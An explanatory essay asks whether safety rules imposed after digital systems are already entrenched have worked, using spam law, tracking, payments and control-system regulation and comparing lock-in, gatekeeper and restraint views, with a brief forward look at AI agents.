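# Has Regulation After the Fact Made Entrenched Digital Infrastructure Safer?

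## What counts as a retrofit and how to judge one

Regulation after the fact means setting safety rules for a technology once many people already depend on it. Email, online advertising that follows people from site to site, social media platforms, online payments and the control systems that run factories and power stations all spread before lawmakers dealt with the spam, surveillance, abuse, fraud and sabotage.

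The internet beneath these systems has a similar history. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that the internet's designers built the network in the 1970s for a small community of academics who trusted one another, and that they thought strong security neither feasible nor desirable. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected. Engineers have been adding security to the running network ever since. The question of whether safety can be added later has returned with AI agents, because they too are spreading ahead of rules on their safety. These are AI systems that act through software tools with limited human supervision.

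### The terms

A *retrofit* is a safety change made to a system that is already in wide use, as when a landlord fits smoke alarms in a block where people already live. *Entrenched infrastructure* is a system, such as a city's water mains, that so many others depend on that replacing or altering it is slow and expensive. Its *installed base* is all the devices, sites or software already running the old version, like the sockets already in walls when a new shape of electric plug is introduced.

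A *gatekeeper* is a party that can block a harm it does not cause, like a pharmacist who turns away a forged prescription. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold such parties liable for misconduct they could have prevented. In digital systems, the gatekeepers are mostly mailbox providers, browser makers and banks. A *legacy exemption* is a clause that spares systems deployed before a rule took effect, like a clause in a building code that limits a wide-staircase requirement to new houses.

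*Displacement* is harm moving to a place, channel or group the rule does not cover, as when burglars respond to alarms on one street by moving to the next. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar shift, with spam-style material spreading to text messages, search engines and social media while email filters improved.

### Why a deployed system resists change

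Replacing a core part of the internet was once possible in a single day. On 1 January 1983 the operators of ARPANET, the US Defense Department network that grew into the internet, permanently switched off its original communication protocol, leaving only TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. ARPANET had one sponsor and few connected computers. International standards bodies later promoted a rival called OSI, backed by European governments and IBM, but it failed to replace TCP/IP. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over TCP/IP.

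One obstacle is backward compatibility, the need for new versions to work with old ones. IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system, became a standard in 1998 but still reaches only about half of internet users, because it does not work directly with the old system and early adopters must pay to run both. Attackers can also exploit continued support for an old version, so a system that accepts both versions may be little safer than one that accepts only the old one.

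Replacement cost is a second obstacle. It includes the equipment and the work of installing and testing the change while keeping the service running. Bucknall and colleagues add that buyers who are used to a cheap, insecure product judge the secure one against that price, and may refuse to pay a sum they would have accepted had the insecure version never existed.

A retrofit can also face a *collective action problem*, in which each party gains from a change only if others also make it, so nobody goes first. Suppose a security upgrade costs a firm 10 and brings it a benefit of 40 if every other firm adopts it, and proportionally less if fewer do. When a tenth of firms have adopted, the upgrade returns 4 and loses money, and it breaks even when a quarter have. A rule that pushes adoption from 10 to 30 percent can therefore start a spread that continues without further enforcement, while a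 rule with a generous legacy exemption that stalls at 20 percent may leave even the adopters losing money. DNSSEC, which lets a computer verify the directory that turns website names into addresses, dates from 2005 and remains at single-digit adoption, partly because of this problem.

These obstacles grow with use, but most of the evidence of harm that would justify a rule also comes from use. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

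### How late the rules came

Measuring how late a regulation came requires a threshold for mass use. A workable one is the first survey year in which at least a fifth of Americans used the system.

Email and the web had both passed that threshold by 2000, when 35 percent of the population used email (InternetNews, *U.S. Internet Population Continues to Grow*) and 52 percent of adults were online (Pew Research Center, *Internet use*). Tracking was already routine. Testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-1117* cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that only 22 percent of websites that let outside firms place cookies (small files that identify a browser) disclosed this to visitors. Online buying reached 21 percent of the population in September 2001, according to NTIA's *Online Activities*, a US Commerce Department survey. Social networks were used by 11 percent of adults in 2006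 and 25 percent in 2008 (Pew Research Center, 2015). Industrial control systems have no user surveys, but programmable controllers went on sale at the end of the 1960s and factories adopted them through the 1970s.

| System | Mass use began | First major safety rule applied | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | 2000 or earlier | 2004: US CAN-SPAM Act | 4 or more |
| Web tracking | 2000 or earlier | 2003: EU ePrivacy Directive (2011 for cookie consent) | 3 or more (11 or more) |
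| Large platforms | 2008 | 2018: Germany's Network Enforcement Act | 10 |
| Industrial control systems | 1970s | 2008: mandatory US power-grid cybersecurity standards | About 30 or more |
| Online payments | 2001 | 2009: India's extra check on online card payments (2019 in the EU) | 8 (18) |

These numbers depend heavily on which rule is counted. The CAN-SPAM Act, the national law on spam, took effect on 1 January 2004 (Congressional Research Service, 2004), but Nevada had approved its own spam law, *Senate Bill No. 13* (Nevada Legislature, 1997), in July 1997, and 36 states had one by the time Congress acted. On tracking, the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC* (2002) required member states to have their laws in force before 31 October 2003, but the consent requirement for cookies came with an amendment due in May 2011. The 2008 date for the power grid is when the federal regulator approved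 the standards, which utilities then phased in. Several rows also compare American usage with another country's law, so they give little more than an order of magnitude.

### Three tests

The first test is whether the deployed systems changed. This depends on *compliance*, meaning whether people do what the rule says, for old systems as well as new ones. Formal compliance can achieve very little. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a US government scheme for sharing warnings about cyber threats. Many companies signed up, but a 2020 Inspector General report found that few had shared anything useful.

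The second test is whether the *outcome* improved: did the harm fall, counting whatever moved elsewhere?

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a law requires 1,000 online shops to add a login check that stops account theft completely wherever a shop installs it. Compliance rises from 20 to 80 percent, or from 200 shops to 800. Thieves commit 10,000 thefts a year both before and after the law, because they move to the shops that still lack the check. Thefts per unprotected shop rise from 12.5 a year to 50. On these figures the law passes the first test and fails the second, but a regulator who looked only at the 600 newly protected shops would see thefts there fall from 7,500 to zero and declare the law a success.

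A law can prevent crimes even if the total stays flat. If thefts held at 10,000 but would have risen to 14,000 without the law, it prevented 4,000. A third test is therefore needed, which is whether the rule caused the outcome or the same thing would have happened anyway. This test can show that a rule worked despite flat harm figures, or that it deserves no credit for good ones.

### Showing that the rule was the cause

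Evaluators can't observe what would have happened without a rule, so they have to estimate it. The crudest way is to assume that it would have matched the year before. In December 1955, after a record year for road deaths, Governor Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for at least thirty days. Deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and he credited the crackdown with saving forty lives.

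In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross placed those two numbers in a series running from 1951 to 1959, which made the crackdown's apparent success look smaller. Deaths had risen more than twice as much from 1954 to 1955 as they then fell. Governments tend to act after unusually bad years, and milder years tend to follow whatever governments do, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Digital safety rules often follow a scandal or a year of record losses, so their evaluators should expect the same problem.

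A longer series helps because an analyst can project the old trend forward and measure the departure from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard model:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the harm in a given month, T is the number of months since the series began, and X is 0 before the rule and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the rule, β₂ is any sudden jump when the rule takes effect, and β₃ is any change in slope afterwards. Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of data, they find that hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11 percent. They left out the change in slope because earlier medical evidence suggested that the benefit would be immediate. Analysts who choose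 which terms to include after seeing the data are liable to mistake chance for an effect.

The method is weakest when something else happens at the same time. Italian hospitals had been phasing in a new test for heart damage since 2000, which could alter how many cases doctors recorded. Record-keeping can also change. Campbell and Ross cite Prussia, where the suicide count rose 20 percent between 1882 and 1883 because the national civil service took over the records from local police. A law that makes banks report fraud could easily produce a similar jump in recorded fraud. Firms that change their systems before the deadline cause the opposite problem, because they blur the break the analyst is looking for.

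A comparison group that the rule did not cover deals with some of this. The difference-in-difference method subtracts the change in the uncovered group from the change in the covered one. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guide to policy evaluation, stresses that this assumes both groups would have kept moving in parallel without the rule. Where no single group fits, analysts can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of several places that together tracked the covered one in earlier years. Researchers did this for California's tobacco programme, using cigarette sales in other states.

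Connecticut shows that even a reasonable comparison can be ambiguous. Campbell and Ross compared it with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Rhode Island's death rate fell more than Connecticut's in 1956 without a crackdown, which seems to undermine the governor's claim. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling, and regression to the mean does not easily explain a widening gap. The statistical evidence was marginal. Campbell and Ross concluded that there had been a sustained fall in deaths, but that nobody could prove the crackdown caused it.

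Comparison groups can also mislead when a rule affects them indirectly, making the rule look more or less effective than it was. If a law pushes 1,000 frauds a year from one country into its neighbour, the count falls by 1,000 in the first and rises by 1,000 in the second. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimate of 2,000 frauds prevented, when the law prevented none. If software makers respond to the law by shipping the safer version everywhere, the neighbour improves too, and the same calculation may show no effect from a law that worked. Both errors are more likely for digital systems than for road traffic because digital systems cross borders so easily.

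Comparing countries is another way to judge a retrofit. When governments adopt similar rules in different years, a fall in harm after each adoption date is hard to attribute to coincidence. But a legal deadline may not be the date a rule takes effect. The European Union's *Directive 2009/136/EC* (2009), the amendment behind the cookie rule, required national laws by 25 May 2011, yet Open Rights Group's *Cookie Directive* lists only five countries that had notified the European Commission of theirs. An analyst who treated the whole EU as covered from that day would be measuring a rule that did not yet exist in most of it. Countries that adopt rules first may also have the worst problem or the most capable regulators, and countries seldom count harm in the same way.

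Campbell and Ross argue that a causal claim can still be credible without a controlled experiment. To challenge it, a critic has to name a plausible rival explanation and say which way it would push the result. For digital systems, the rival explanation is very often action by a gatekeeper, such as a browser maker. Encryption spread across the web after free security certificates became available, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government ordered all federal sites to support it by the end of 2016. These changes came within a few years of one another, so a single adoption curve is not enough to separate their effects.

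## Three views on rules that arrive after mass deployment

People who agree on how to evaluate a late rule can still expect very different results from it. Some expect little, because they think a system in mass use has become too hard to change (the *lock-in view*). Others expect good results as long as the rule binds a party that can stop the harm (the *gatekeeper view*). Still others think that engineers, markets and courts would usually do better without the rule (the *restraint view*). People who hold these views do not use these labels themselves.

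### The lock-in view

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can change a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see both and found them hard to undo.

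Most attempts to escape the dilemma focus on improving prediction, and Collingridge thought they would fail. An insurer can price the risk of fire because it knows the ways a house can burn and roughly how often each happens. A legislator in 1908 could not have listed the effects of mass car ownership, let alone estimated their probabilities. Collingridge therefore concentrated on making technologies easier to change once they are mature. Mature technologies are hard to change, he argued, because they come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many.

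His remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and undoing it costs little. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping other options open. He also warned that it is usually expensive.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his thinking, much of which concerns scale. Collingridge studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, looking for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. These features can save money once a technology works, but they make mistakes slow and expensive to correct. He preferred many small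 units, which let people change course gradually.

Email shows a limit to this advice. Its servers can be small, cheap and quick to install, and many independent organisations run them, but email is still hard to change because each server has to keep exchanging messages with the others. In digital systems, the dependence between units can matter more than their size.

Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's remedy, flexible design, depends on estimates that Collingridge himself says developers cannot make. Suppose a developer can spend an extra 10 on a flexible design that would cut the cost of a later repair from 200 to 50. The flexible design saves 150 if the repair proves necessary, so it is worth the extra 10 if the chance of needing the repair is above one in fifteen. A developer who cannot estimate that chance, or the cost of the later repair, has no way to decide. Croy adds that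 some errors will be trivial, and that developers in a hurry may reasonably accept less flexibility.

Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. Nobody could predict the effects of the car in 1908, but those of the electric car were much easier to predict in 1990, because people had decades of experience with cars. He recommends that developers include at least some correctable options among those they pursue. Genus and Stirling likewise read Collingridge as wanting people to learn from similar past decisions. On either reading, the history of email or online payments is useful evidence for anyone designing the next network, even if nobody can foresee exactly what will go wrong.

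The car also shows that regulating an entrenched technology is possible, even when it is costly and slow. Governments eventually took lead out of petrol and required exhaust controls on new cars. Because cars wear out, a rule for new vehicles reaches most of the fleet as owners replace old ones, so a legacy exemption matters less. It matters far more for a communication protocol, which can run for decades on new machines without being replaced.

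In October 2026 Bucknall and colleagues applied a similar argument to internet protocols. They call the result of neglecting security early on a *security debt*, a backlog of work that costs more the longer people leave it. They divide the obstacles to clearing it into practical and economic ones. *Practical* obstacles are material constraints that hold up a secure version that already exists, such as backward compatibility, replacement cost and the extra computing that cryptographic checks require. *Economic* obstacles arise when people could install the secure version without great difficulty but have too little reason to, as in a collective action problem.

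Web encryption faced both practical and economic obstacles. Certificates cost money, and many administrators found them very difficult to set up. Website owners also had little economic incentive to encrypt, because they bore little of the direct cost when someone intercepted a visitor's traffic. The main early exception was online payments, where the card industry's own rules required encryption.

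A flaw that the computer scientist Steve Bellovin described in 1989 illustrates the economic obstacle. The internet's core protocols could not check that a packet of data came from the address it carried, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine. Suppose 100 networks could each stop forged traffic from leaving their own machines at a cost of 5 a year. Each network that did so would prevent 20 of damage, spread evenly over all 100, so it would recover only 0.2 of the 5 it spent. If all 100 did it, each would spend 5, avoid 20 and end up 15 better off.

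No network has a reason to start filtering or to keep doing it. Even when the other 99 filter, the last one saves 4.8 a year by not filtering. An upgrade that mainly protects its buyer can spread on its own once enough others have it, but filtering never will, because nearly all of its benefit goes to other people. To keep networks filtering, a rule would have to stay in force indefinitely or change who bears the loss.

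The debt grows with adoption because the obstacles grow too. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, could accumulate such a debt, though they do not show that it already has. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, concludes that regulators and developers should work together early and often, testing rules and technology side by side. That may help a system that is still taking shape, but it does much less for one that millions of people already use.

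The history of encryption is also the best evidence against the lock-in view. The web did adopt encryption after free certificates, browser warnings and a government mandate, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI agents. A defender of the lock-in view can reply that the change took about two decades, during which most traffic was open to interception. If so, late action can succeed, but an evaluation that starts from the date of the rule will leave out most of the harm caused by the delay.

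### The gatekeeper view

Legislators often begin by threatening wrongdoers directly. In 1997 the US Congress passed the No Electronic Theft Act, which let prosecutors charge people who wilfully shared copyrighted works online even if they made no money from it. Zittrain (2006) observes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that the new offence could not bring copying back to its earlier level without a matching increase in enforcement. Because the internet lets people do substantial harm at a distance while remaining hard to identify, people who hold the gatekeeper view look for someone else to regulate.

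The psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the term "gatekeeper" in 1947 for the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the family table. Laidlaw (2010) explains in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that governments later found the idea useful because a gatekeeper usually gains nothing from others' misconduct and may have better information or more resources than the state for stopping it.

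Kraakman, writing about lawyers, accountants and other professionals, thought the law should use gatekeepers only when four conditions are met. For example, suppose a website abroad sells fake medicines and a bank processes its card payments.

1. *The misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it.* The seller uses a false name and lives in a country that will not extradite him.
2. *Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.* The bank earns a fee on each sale, and customers rarely connect a later illness with the pills.
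3. *The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.* If the seller can move to another bank within a day, the rule achieves little.
4. *Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.* A bank can inspect a shop's website before opening an account, but it cannot test the shop's pills.

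Cutting off the wrongdoer's alternatives is often the hardest condition for a digital rule to meet. A rule that binds a few dominant firms is therefore more promising than one that binds thousands of small ones, even if both cover the same amount of traffic, because the small firms' customers can move more easily to a competitor the rule doesn't cover.

Kraakman also distinguished three gatekeeper roles. A *whistleblower* reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a *bouncer* refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, and a *chaperone* monitors a client closely over a long relationship, as an accountant does. Zittrain points out that a law making online services responsible for defamatory posts requires something like a chaperone, yet the service has no close relationship with the people posting and no easy way to judge whether they are telling the truth. A rule that needs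 only a bouncer should therefore be easier to comply with.

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued that security often fails because the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it breaks. Their example was cash machine fraud. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to either refund the money or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks could generally insist that their machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying.

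British banks therefore seemed better off, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore thought the likely reason was *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless. The argument implies that a regulator need not know which security measure is best, because a bank that pays for fraud has a reason to find out.

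A comparison of two countries cannot show that liability was the cause, since their banking systems differed in other ways. However, banks that dismiss complaints are likely to record fewer frauds, so British losses were probably larger than they looked, which would strengthen the argument. Timing is a bigger problem for anyone using the case to defend late rules, because the main American protection dates from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, when cash machines were still spreading. The comparison is therefore better evidence for putting losses on the party in control than for doing so late.

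*Who Controls the Internet?* (Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, 2006) argues that governments can enforce national law on a borderless network. They cannot easily punish a publisher overseas, but they can put pressure on the internet providers, search engines, banks and company branches within their territory. This control is imperfect, but it can still discourage most people by making the forbidden activity more expensive and less convenient.

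One of their main cases began in 2000, when French campaigners sued Yahoo over Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French. Experts advising the court estimated that it could identify about 70 percent of them from their internet addresses, and more if it also asked users for their nationality. The judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from the items or pay daily fines, and the company had a French subsidiary whose assets the court could reach. In January 2001 Yahoo banned such items from all its auctions. It maintained that it had its own reasons, so even in this case it is open to argument whether the order caused the ban.

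Critics of the gatekeeper view worry most about innocent users. A gatekeeper that is liable for every harm it lets through, but not for blocking harmless activity, will tend to block too much. Suppose a suspicious payment of 200 has a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent. If the bank is liable for the full amount and earns a fee of 1, allowing the payment costs it 10 on average, so it will refuse, and 19 of every 20 customers it refuses will be honest. Kraakman's analysis took such harm to innocent users into account, and a defender can reply that the law should weigh it before choosing a gatekeeper and should penalise wrongful refusals too.

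Laidlaw objects instead that a company acting as a gatekeeper takes on a role that usually belongs to the state, but has no general duty to serve the public. The people it excludes may have no effective way to challenge it. She thinks traditional gatekeeper theory treats these people only as possible wrongdoers and neglects their rights to speech and privacy. Even if gatekeeping reduces the harm a rule targets, it may cause another harm that the rule's evaluators don't count.

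There may also be no intermediary left to regulate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain notes that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, because newer peer-to-peer networks no longer needed a central service that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to software authors, who might have to write programs they could recall or modify after installation. That would give regulators a new point of control, but take away some of users' freedom to run what they like on their own machines. The objection is weaker for mainstream email, browsing and card payments, which still pass through large intermediaries.

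### The restraint view

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularised the phrase *permissionless innovation* in a 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. He contrasts this with a precautionary approach, in which fear of hypothetical worst cases guides policy.

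In *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, Dickinson makes a legal case for similar restraint. He argues that new technologies tend to produce wonder, then fear, then legislation. The Catholic Church at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later came to fear it. Novels, comic books, films, radio and video games also caused alarm. In his view, much of the resulting law is unnecessary because general law already covers the misconduct. Fraud is illegal whatever device the fraudster uses, and someone who suffers an injury can sue.

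He also doubts, mostly on economic grounds, that legislators and agencies can do better than general law. A few large companies have a great deal at stake in a technology rule, while its costs are spread thinly over the public, so the companies lobby harder and tend to shape the result. Officials lack the detailed and changing knowledge they would need to write a good rule. Once they have written one, the amendment procedures can be so burdensome that the rule stays in force after the technology has moved on, a problem scholars call *ossification*.

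Dickinson's most concrete evidence is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it did not have the means to comply. If larger firms can absorb the cost of complying, a rule aimed at big platforms may leave them with fewer rivals. This is evidence of how a rule can harm competition, but judging the law also requires knowing whether it made children safer.

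*Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* is a January 2025 reply from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, to people who say Congress waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The paper denies that early rules would have produced a better online world, on the grounds that people disagree about what a better one would be. Some want platforms to remove more controversial material, and others want them to remove less.

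Agreement on a goal may not help either. ITIF thinks Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago, but legislators have long disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue, whether a national law should pre-empt state ones, and whether companies should need consent before collecting data. ITIF asks how Congress could have settled these matters twenty years earlier, with less knowledge. It does accept rules that address specific harms the market is badly placed to deal with.

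This last concession brings ITIF close to endorsing regulation after the fact. If lawmakers should wait until they can identify a specific harm, their rules will usually arrive after many people have adopted the technology. Thierer's promise to deal with problems later also depends on late rules. The restraint view therefore assumes that problems will still be easy to fix after waiting, which the lock-in view denies. If Collingridge was right that established technologies are hard to change, the freedom to experiment early will make later problems harder to fix.

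Relying on courts also works poorly when each victim loses very little. If a deceptive practice costs ten million people five cents each, the total is $500,000, but nobody will hire a lawyer over five cents. Group lawsuits can help if the wrongdoer is identifiable and has money. Zittrain notes that the people behind early online defamation were often hard to find and probably unable to pay damages, so plaintiffs sued the online services instead.

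Courts can also create bad incentives, as two American defamation cases show. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller and held that it was not responsible for a newsletter it had no reason to know was defamatory. In 1995 a New York court held Prodigy, a rival service, to the stricter standard of a newspaper publisher because it screened its message boards for objectionable material. The decisions gave services a reason to stop screening. In 1996 Congress overrode the Prodigy decision with Section 230, a statute that protects services whether or not they remove material.

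Dickinson could fairly respond that higher courts might have corrected the error in time, and that a statute removing liability is very different from the detailed technology rules he opposes. The episode still counts against the claim that old law is ready for new technology, because judges applied an established distinction between publishers and distributors and reached a result that legislators felt they had to undo within a year.

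The restraint and gatekeeper views have more in common than their politics suggest. Zittrain traces gatekeeper liability to vicarious liability, the old common-law doctrine that makes employers responsible for their employees' wrongdoing. Making banks pay for cash-machine fraud also relies on an ordinary principle of responsibility for loss, and it lets engineers choose the technology. The two camps disagree about whether legislators should assign that responsibility when courts have not, and about how much to trust companies to improve without it.

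### Changing the surroundings instead

All three views focus on the technology or the companies that run it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for putting more effort into society's ability to cope with AI. They describe two opposed attitudes, one that expects superintelligence to sweep aside every institution and another that treats existing institutions as fixed and expects the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and his colleagues consider AI transformative, but they expect its effects to be slowed by how fast people and organisations can change.

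Narayanan and Kapoor used the same reasoning in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. If AI diffuses slowly through organisations, people have some time to learn from its harms and respond, so late rules are more likely to work than the lock-in view suggests. Kapoor and colleagues also agree with the restraint view that limits on adoption can block real improvements, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

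They differ from it in calling for serious institutional reform. In medicine, they would ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, since AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. On risk, they want many defences at once and call resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected of them. For instance, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can keep working after an attack that its software failed to stop.

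Resilience suits entrenched systems because it leaves them in place and can work even when the wrongdoer is unknown. But the people in danger may have to pay for it. If 5,000 hospitals each spend $100,000 on recovery systems because one supplier's software is insecure, they spend $500 million in total. If the supplier could have fixed the fault for $10 million, a rule binding the supplier would be far cheaper. Resilience makes more sense where no such supplier exists, or where attackers will keep finding new faults however good the software is.

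### Five questions that divide them

These disagreements come down largely to questions of fact, and the answers need not be the same for every system.

The gatekeeper view depends on whether a rule can reach a party able to stop the harm, which varies with the harm and the party. A browser maker, for instance, can block a tracking technique in its own browser but cannot control what a shop does with a customer's purchase history. Where no party has enough control, or where wrongdoers can easily avoid the one that does, a late rule has to change everyone's behaviour at once, and the lock-in view becomes much more persuasive.

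Evaluators also have to ask whether compliance changes the outcome, because a rule can reach the right party and produce only paperwork. Lock-in writers expect problems when the old, insecure version remains available alongside the new one. Restraint writers expect them when a rule prescribes a procedure and attackers find another method. The theory behind the cash-machine comparison suggests avoiding both problems by making a firm pay for losses and letting it choose how to prevent them. If that is right, rules that assign losses should outperform rules that prescribe measures, and the difference should grow as attackers adapt.

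The restraint view expects that change would often have come without a law, and the card industry's encryption requirement is a good example of a private rule. But companies also act to keep legislators away. Dickinson himself cites research by the legal scholar Kate Klonick, who found that social media platforms moderated content partly to forestall regulation. A voluntary change made under threat of legislation should be credited partly to the law, even if no bill passed.

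The central question in the lock-in view is whether the installed base can be altered at bearable cost. Much depends on who controls updates. If a manufacturer can send a repair over the internet to a million devices, a fix that takes $1 million to write costs one dollar per device. If each device needs a $200 visit from a technician, the same repair costs another $200 million, and the owners have to arrange the visits. Replacement rates matter too, since a rule for new equipment takes effect sooner on phones than on power stations, which are replaced less often. Late rules should therefore work best where a few companies control the updates, which is also where critics worry most about the power of gatekeepers.

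The last question is *who pays, and whether the harm moves elsewhere*. A rule can make the party that controls a system pay for its failures, or it can leave the burden on customers, small competitors or honest users whom a cautious gatekeeper turns away. It can also move the harm to another country. Suppose a country's payment rule costs $30 million a year and prevents $50 million of fraud at home, but $25 million of that fraud moves to its neighbours. The country is $20 million better off, but the world as a whole is $5 million worse off.

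## Whether spam laws could reach spammers

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, most of it advertising or fraud. It was a nuisance on early computer networks well before it became a business. In 1994 the American lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised their immigration services on more than 5,500 discussion boards at once, then wrote a book urging others to do the same.

### Why email invited it

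Sending one more email costs almost nothing. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, cites an operation in which one message in 12.5 million produced a buyer. If that buyer spends $100 and the spammer earns a 40 percent commission, the spammer profits as long as sending a million messages costs less than $3.20. At the same response rate, a company paying 50 cents a letter would spend $6.25 million to get one buyer.

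Email also did not verify senders, so a spammer could put any name and address on a message. Most spam came from botnets, networks of other people's computers that criminals control through malicious software, so an investigator who traced a message often found another victim. Recipients and their email providers bore the burden of storing, filtering and deleting the spam.

In the findings that open the CAN-SPAM Act, the US Congress estimated in 2003 that unsolicited commercial mail made up over half of all email, up from 7 percent in 2001 (U.S. Code, 2021).

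### What CAN-SPAM required

The Act lets companies send unsolicited advertising email to anyone who has not objected, a rule known as *opt-out*. (Under an *opt-in* rule, the company needs permission first.) Each message must have accurate routing information and an accurate subject line, be identified as an advertisement, give a postal address and offer a working way to unsubscribe. Once a recipient unsubscribes, the sender has ten business days to stop. Penalties are higher for violators who also collect addresses automatically from websites, generate them by guesswork or relay mail through computers they have no right to use.

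Ordinary recipients cannot sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is the main enforcer, while other regulators cover industries such as banking and aviation. State attorneys general and internet providers can also sue. A state can claim up to $250 a message and a provider up to $100, with caps on the total unless the sender forged the routing information. The FTC's current guidance lists a maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per email.

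Spammers face these large sums only if someone finds them and brings a case. *Silence of the Spam*, a law review article, argues that every authorised enforcer lacks either the incentive or the resources to do so. Congress gave the FTC no extra money to enforce the law. Internet providers had little reason to pursue spammers on their own networks, because recipients bore most of the cost.

The Act made little use of gatekeepers. It left email providers free to refuse mail, which they were already doing. It also made a business liable for knowingly letting others promote it in messages with forged routing information. The business's suppliers were exempt unless they owned most of it, or knew about the messages and profited from them, so a bank handling card payments for an online pharmacy would normally not have been liable.

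### The state laws it replaced

Of the 36 state laws that predated CAN-SPAM, 22 required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware had adopted opt-in rules. CAN-SPAM pre-empted state rules written specifically for commercial email, except where they prohibited falsity or deception. California's opt-in law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004, the same day as the federal Act, so it never applied. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributes the Act's strong industry support to pre-emption.

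Congress had a respectable argument for a single rule. An email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so an honest company mailing a million people could not tell which state's law applied to each of them. But pre-emption also prevented the comparison that would have been most useful to an evaluator, between spam in California under an opt-in rule and spam in neighbouring states under opt-out rules.

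The exception for deception has preserved some state law. In November 2004 a Virginia court sentenced Jeremy Jaynes, whom Government Technology describes as one of the world's ten biggest spammers, to nine years in prison under the state's statute, but the state's supreme court later overturned the conviction. Private plaintiffs are still suing companies they can find. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025) reports such suits over misleading marketing emails in California and Washington, with penalties of up to $1,000 per email in California.

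### Whether spammers complied

Early counts found that few spam messages complied with the law. In January 2004 the filtering company Commtouch found that fewer than 1 percent of bulk messages met its requirements, according to eWeek's *CAN-SPAM Misses Mark* (2004). The security vendor MX Logic checked 10,000 random spam messages every week that year. InternetNews' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005) reports that 3 percent complied over the year, with a low of 0.54 percent in July and a high of 7 percent in December. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported that in a later year the figure never reached 1 percent. A smaller hand count that Kigerl cites found higher compliance, but it also fell, from 14.3 percent six months after the Act took effect to 5.7 percent two years later.

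Filtering companies benefit when people believe that laws don't work, and nobody had measured compliance before 2004. The compliance rate can also fall because the law is working. Suppose 140 of every 1,000 unwanted messages comply with the law, and recipients use the unsubscribe links to stop 100 of them. Only 40 of the remaining 900 comply, so the rate falls from 14 percent to 4.4 percent even though the law has removed a tenth of the unwanted mail. A low and falling rate shows that most remaining spammers ignored the law, but it is weak evidence about whether marketers who obeyed it sent less.

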